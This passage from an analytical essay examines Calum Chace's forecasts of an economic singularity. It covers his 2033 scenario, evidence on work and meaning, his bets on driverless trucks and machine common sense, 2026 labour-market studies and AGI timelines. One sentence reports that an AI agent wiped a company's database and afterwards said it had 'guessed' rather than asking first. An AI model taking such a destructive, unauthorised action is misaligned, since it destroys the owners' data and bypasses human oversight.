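The 2026 discussion paper is Chace's fullest attempt to imagine the politics of the transition. He sets its story in 2033 but doesn't claim that events will follow it. Several companies release AI agents with as much common sense as an adult. Firms that adopt them gain such a cost advantage that competitors must follow or go bust, and within months most companies in rich countries have replaced most of their staff. Governments have emergency plans, but these were rushed and have gaps. Some countries ban the agents, but their economies fall behind and most lift the bans within a year. Two governments nationalise the AI companies in their countries. The rest regulate them very tightly, and an owner who fights back is supported only by people he pays.

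Chace takes encouragement from the Covid pandemic, when governments that had seemed sluggish paid millions of people to stay at home. He calls this the largest experiment ever in something like UBI, though he accepts that it was ruinously expensive and could not have lasted long. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because furlough schemes mostly replaced part of a wage for people with jobs to return to, and governments could borrow against the tax they expected those people to soon pay again. After an economic singularity, wages would never return, so the money would have to come from the machines' output straight away.

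The story is thinnest at that point. Nearly everyone agrees that the AI companies must share their wealth, and two owners hand their companies over to their governments. Chace then lists what remains to be settled even with willing owners:

- how much each person should get, given that needs differ
- who decides, and how far to rely on AI in deciding
- how countries without AI companies get a share
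- how to overcome opposition to radical redistribution
- how to prevent corruption permanently

Chace ends with twelve open questions. In one, he asks what happens to democracy if most citizens depend on transfers from a few firms. In another, he treats more central planning as seemingly inevitable, which is in tension with his hope of keeping markets. If the state decides what everyone receives and supervises the companies that make nearly everything, it isn't clear how capitalist Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism would be.

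### Would people miss their jobs?

Chace thinks most people worry too much about losing the meaning in their lives and too little about losing their income. His main evidence is Gallup's survey of workers. In his 2025 article, he cites the 2024 results, from 128,000 people, as showing that only 20% find a meaningful connection in their jobs. In the 2026 paper, the figure is about 15%. He adds that aristocrats lived well for centuries without jobs, that comfortable retired people rarely want their jobs back, and that children find meaning everywhere.

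Gallup's figure counts workers the company calls "engaged", which is different from counting those who think their work matters. Gallup measures engagement with a dozen questions, such as whether people know what their employer expects of them, have the right equipment and have had recent praise. Only one is about whether the organisation's purpose makes the job feel important. A nurse with a bad manager and broken equipment could count as disengaged and still think her work is the most important thing she does. The survey also can't show what else people would lose with the job, such as company, a routine and a respectable answer when someone asks what they do.

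Research on unemployment suggests that the loss is real. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in local life. They were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of lacking work from those of lacking money.

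In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running survey of German households to follow people who went from long-term unemployment straight into retirement. These people had no job before or after, but their satisfaction with life rose markedly once they counted as retired. People who retired from a job showed little change. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from breaking a social expectation that people of working age should work.

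This partly supports Chace. If nobody had a job, the expectation might fade, and joblessness might feel like retirement. But the expectation would probably last through a transition in which 40% of people had no work and the rest still did, so the years before full automation could be worse for the jobless than the years after it. His other examples are also special cases. Aristocrats had high status and often estates or regiments to run, retired people have a career behind them, and children have school and parents.

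In 2017 and 2018 Finland gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month without conditions, and let them keep it if they found work. By Kay's figures, that was a fifth of median full-time earnings. The official evaluation in 2020 found that the recipients worked an average of 78 days in the year from November 2017, about six more than the comparison group. A change to the benefit rules halfway through the experiment made that result harder to interpret. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for the comparison group, but fewer than a third of the recipients responded.

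The trial is good evidence against the fear that unconditional money makes people give up. It's weaker evidence about a world without jobs, because the recipients lived among working people and could look for work themselves. Lindsay makes this point about the trials in Chace's book, whose participants knew the money would soon stop.

### How much of a plan is this?

Readers of the 2016 book complained that it proposed too little. Leis wanted "solutions and proactive steps we can take right now", and took the advice to monitor and prepare as a sign that nobody can do much until the problem is visible. Fred Benson, another Goodreads reviewer, thought the title misleading because the book says little about how AI would kill capitalism or what would replace it. He compared the book to an outline for a longer one. Chace had more or less acknowledged this at the launch, when he wrote of the new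 economy he thought necessary that "we haven't even started sketching out what it might look like".

The 2026 paper only partly addresses the complaint. It breaks "we need a new economic system" into questions that economists and officials could work on separately, and it calls for a measure that would make monitoring more useful by giving warning of the event. But it doesn't propose a tax rate, a budget or a design for the body that would distribute the money. Chace says that "we currently have no plan" and asks readers to send proposals.

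Others had published more specific ideas by then. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic set out policy options for different degrees of disruption, including taxes on AI use and a national wealth fund with stakes in AI companies. It offered them for study and did not endorse them. These are concrete versions of Chace's tax on the owners, though they don't amount to a plan. A year later Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, devoted most of a speech at the IMF's annual meeting to how humanity could share the benefits of AI. He told the economists and policymakers there to expect faster change than they were preparing for (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

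EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was promoting support to help people into work, with the welfare bill on course to reach £431 billion in 2031–32. Such support makes sense while employers are still hiring, but it would be no use in the world Chace describes.

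## How have the forecasts fared?

The book's main forecast is not due yet. In 2015 Chace gave it three decades, so nothing that had happened by December 2026 could settle it. In an interview with the Mixed Migration Centre (2019), a research body, he said that half the population or more would probably be unemployable in about 30 years, but that this would not happen within ten. He also made forecasts with nearer dates, mainly about drivers, and bet money against three sceptics.

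In one of his "un-forecasts", Chace imagines that it is 2025 and almost all of America's five million professional drivers are out of work. The government calms them by replacing 80% of their income for two years. Other people on welfare then protest that they get less, and many thousands of lawyers, whose salaries the government can't afford to match, start losing their jobs too. Chace probably published the undated piece in the second half of 2016. He says in a footnote that it is "not a prediction", so it would be unfair to mark it as a failed one. However, he set it only about five years earlier than he really expected such events to happen.

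### Self-driving vehicles as the early warning

In a blog post that seems to date from late summer 2016, Chace counted 3.5 million truck drivers, 650,000 bus drivers and 230,000 taxi drivers in the United States. He wrote that by 2030 most of them would have either found a new profession or joined the long-term unemployed.

Chace expected self-driving vehicles to change public opinion. In *Don't panic*, written after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, he calls them the probable "canary in the coal mine". He argues that people can ignore translation software but not a lorry with nobody in it, especially since driving is hard to learn and society doesn't let people do it until they are nearly adults. He predicted that driverless vehicles would go on sale within a decade, perhaps within five years, and that fleet owners would lay off drivers quickly in the decade after that. Most people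 would soon know someone who used to drive for a living and would start to fear for their own jobs. He expected panic "in a decade or so", which means around 2027, and very few professional drivers by some point in the 2030s.

Self-driving vehicles arrived roughly on time. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and provided about 15 million rides in 2025. That is still far fewer than the roughly 11 billion trips and deliveries Uber arranged worldwide in 2024. Trucks have been slower. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the front seat at the truck maker's request.

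The layoffs did not follow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks in 2016 and about two million in the mid-2020s. Chace bet Daniel Lemire, a Canadian professor of computer science, that the number would fall to 250,000 by the end of 2030. The loser gives $100 to a charity of the winner's choice. When they made the bet, the number had to fall by about 14% a year for Chace to win. Starting from two million at the end of 2026, it would have to fall by about 40% a year for four years.

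Lemire (2017), in *Betting against techno-unemployment*, gave reasons to doubt mass technological unemployment that have held up well. A working prototype is a long way from a fleet, and laws can delay adoption for decades. New Jersey and Oregon still banned self-service petrol pumps at the time, though these had been common elsewhere since the 1970s, and Oregon lifted its ban only in 2023. Cheaper transport might also make the industry grow, leaving people to drive the less common routes. And an occupation can shrink through retirement and reduced hiring, with few layoffs. American journalism lost nearly two-thirds of its jobs between 1990 and 2016 without causing a national emergency.

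Chace seems to accept that self-driving cars failed as a warning. The 2026 episode of Future Around & Find Out lists "Why self-driving cars didn't wake us up" among the topics he discussed. His forecast for 2030 is still four years away, but it can now come true only if driving jobs collapse, and they have not begun to.

### Common sense within a decade

The book's boldest near-term claim came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then working at Google. In May 2015, Android Authority (2015) reported Hinton's view that "thought vectors", which represent a thought as a sequence of numbers, could give machines something like human common sense within a decade. Chace repeated the forecast in the book and added that within a decade machines would probably be better than people at recognising images and understanding speech, and "may even be possessed of common sense".

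In his review, Hanson offered $5,000 against Chace's $100 that no AI would have "full human level common sense" by then. Chace accepted, and they set the deadline at July 23, 2026, fourteen months after Hinton's decade ran out. At 50-to-1, Chace needed to give Hinton only about a 2% chance of being right to break even, while Hanson had to be at least about 98% sure that Hinton was wrong. Lemire (2016), in *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, sided with Chace at those odds, although he thought nobody had any idea how to solve the problem.

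The two men didn't define common sense precisely, but they appointed David Wood, who chaired the London Futurists, as judge. The book describes common sense as a mental model of the world that lets someone predict the results of an action, and gives an example from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College. A person knows that if someone throws a chair from a stage into the audience, people will raise their hands to protect themselves and some will be hurt or upset.

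By that standard Hinton was right, since any good chatbot could explain the flying chair well before the deadline. By December 2026 the strongest AI systems were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An OpenAI model had also disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…*). Hanson's wording requires more than this. Future Around & Find Out also mentions an AI agent that wiped a company's database and then wrote that it had "guessed", where a new employee with ordinary common sense would have asked someone first.

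The outcome of the bet is unclear, but Chace came close to conceding it in a discussion paper in mid-2026, the year the bet fell due. He wrote that AIs could not yet take over whole jobs, mainly because they lacked common sense. Lemire had suggested a test that would have made the bet easier to judge. A program would have to play a new video game competently within minutes, perhaps at the level of a five-year-old, without instructions or thousands of practice games. He wanted the test to include many different games so that nobody could prepare a program for one of them.

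### The labour market in 2026

In the book, Chace listed abilities that machines would probably have within a decade and wrote that it was hard to believe they would not have "a profound impact on the job market". Machines did acquire most of those abilities, so his forecast about jobs can be checked too.

*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, with roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person. It describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. If AI were replacing workers in the first group, their unemployment should have risen faster, but it had not. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment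 noticeably over the following year.

Anthropic has reasons to prefer reassuring findings, but this one contradicts its own chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest.

McCrory's comparison, however, leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. Other researchers have found the clearest signs of harm among young people starting out. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first study, published a year earlier and based on records from the payroll company ADP, had put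 the gap at 13%.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looked at workers of all ages and found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to hiring that never happened and name AI as a possible cause. The estimate assumes the earlier trend would have continued, but many firms hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would equal about 1% of American employment.

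Results from other countries are also mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Young Canadians were also losing ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

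AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some office jobs, at least in the United States and France, but the effect isn't profound. The book was mostly right about the machines but has so far been wrong about their effect on employment. McCrory's explanation is that there is no occupation in the Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task, so someone still has to do the rest and catch the mistakes.

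### From rising unemployment to an avalanche

In 2016 Chace expected unemployment to build up over time. His argument that the economy would run short of customers assumes this, and the un-forecast about drivers follows the same pattern, with one profession after another claiming benefits.

He still held something like this view in December 2017, when he made a $400 bet with Rob Atkinson, the president of ITIF, an American technology policy institute. Atkinson bet that US unemployment would be below 8% in 2035. ITIF (2017) quotes Chace as saying that the full impact was unlikely by then but that it "should be appreciable". The bet is a poor test of his view. Chace could win because of an ordinary recession, since unemployment reached 10% in 2009, and Atkinson could win if people who had lost hope of finding work stopped looking, because the official rate excludes them.

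By September 2025 Chace had changed his mind about how unemployment would rise. He now called the idea that it would rise gradually, profession by profession, a misapprehension and an example of the lump of labour fallacy. The criticism applies to his own earlier stories. In his new view, nearly everyone stays in work, though people have to change jobs faster and faster, until machines learn to do the last jobs that only people could do. The economy then goes from full employment to almost none in an "avalanche".

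The low unemployment of 2026 doesn't show whether Chace's current view is right, because he expects unemployment to stay low until shortly before paid work ends, and economists who expect no avalanche of job losses also predict low unemployment now. It does count against the 2016 version of his forecast, in which trouble would already have been visible. His new view also makes his bet with Atkinson harder to win, because if the avalanche comes in 2040, unemployment in 2035 should be normal.

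The avalanche view assumes that displaced workers can do whatever jobs are left. Suppose the last two human occupations were surgery and plumbing. Few former office workers could become surgeons, and if millions trained as plumbers, plumbers' pay would collapse. Unemployment or falling wages would appear well before machines could do everything. For the economy to stay healthy until the last moment, the remaining jobs have to be plentiful and fairly easy to learn, and machines have to become able to do them all at about the same time.

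In 2026 Chace emphasised that machines lack common sense. If that is why nearly every job still needs a person, one breakthrough could open nearly every job to machines. He suggests it could come from larger models, from systems that learn from the physical world or simulations of it, or from an invention as important as deep learning. Employers would still have to reorganise their businesses around the new machines, and Lemire's examples suggest that this can take decades. Chace expects competition to speed it up.

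### What could count as evidence?

Economists complain that there are no data to support the thesis. Chace replies in the 2026 paper that the transition hasn't started, just as there were no data about international air travel in 1908. But there were data about aeroplanes. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and on the last day of 1908 Wilbur Wright flew for more than two hours. Someone following those figures had good reason to expect a flight across the English Channel, which came the next summer.

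METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, publishes a similar measure. It times people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But these tasks have clear goals and easily checked answers, so doing well on them is weak evidence of the grasp of context that Chace thinks is missing. Progress on Lemire's unfamiliar games, or on running a small office for a month without supervision, would be more relevant.

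Some economic signs should also appear before an avalanche. If people must change jobs faster and faster, surveys will show workers switching occupations more often. ITIF's 2017 history of American jobs found this kind of churn at a historic low, so a sustained rise would be noticeable. Pay should weaken in the occupations that displaced workers crowd into, and the number of occupations in which a machine can do every task should rise from zero. None of these would prove the thesis, because an ordinary wave of automation could cause the first two. In the book, Chace also welcomed Hanson's proposal for prediction markets on when machines will take particular jobs, which would at least produce dated forecasts from people who stand to lose their bets if they are wrong.

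Chace's thesis would also be wrong if companies could buy machines agreed to have human-level common sense for less than the cost of staff, and most adults still earned a living five or ten years later. Until such machines exist, he can always reply that the job losses he predicts have not started.

### Earlier dates and a smaller gap

Chace has brought his forecast date forward, though not by much. His 2015 and 2019 statements point to the second half of the 2040s. In September 2025 he called 2040 "a very reasonable possibility" and thought this decade too soon because human inertia slows automation. By mid-2026 he suggested the date might be in the 2030s.

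His AGI forecast has changed far more. In 2015 he thought AGI was four to eight decades away, and in 2019 he guessed that superintelligence might take 70 years. By 2025 he expected superintelligence to arrive within only a few years of the economic singularity. In one of his early un-forecasts, he had already imagined the two happening together, with DeepMind switching on the first AGI in 2032 during violent protests over lost jobs.

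This changes Chace's argument as well as his dates. When he accepted Hanson's bet, he wrote that a machine with common sense would still be a long way short of AGI. The agents in his 2033 scenario have the common sense of an adult and can do any task that a person can, which is more or less his definition of AGI. The economic singularity now depends on much the same breakthrough as AGI, instead of coming decades earlier from a collection of narrower machines. Doubts about when AGI will arrive are therefore also doubts about when jobs will disappear. Governments would also have only a few years to build a new economy before superintelligence changed everything again.

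Other forecasters disagree widely about that breakthrough. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance to "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. Chace's dates are about a decade earlier, even though his event includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. His threshold is lower in one respect, because machines could replace most workers without beating those at the 90th percentile.

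Economists' employment forecasts are further from his. In the 2026 paper, Chace cites *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) as predicting a permanent 13% fall in labour force participation by 2050, and complains that it is "only" 13%. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. A fall of 13% would leave about 54%, and a fall of 13 percentage points would leave 49%. Either would be a serious social change, partly because an ageing population already pulls the figure down. But roughly half of adults would still be in the labour force in 2050, ten years after Chace thinks there may be almost no jobs.
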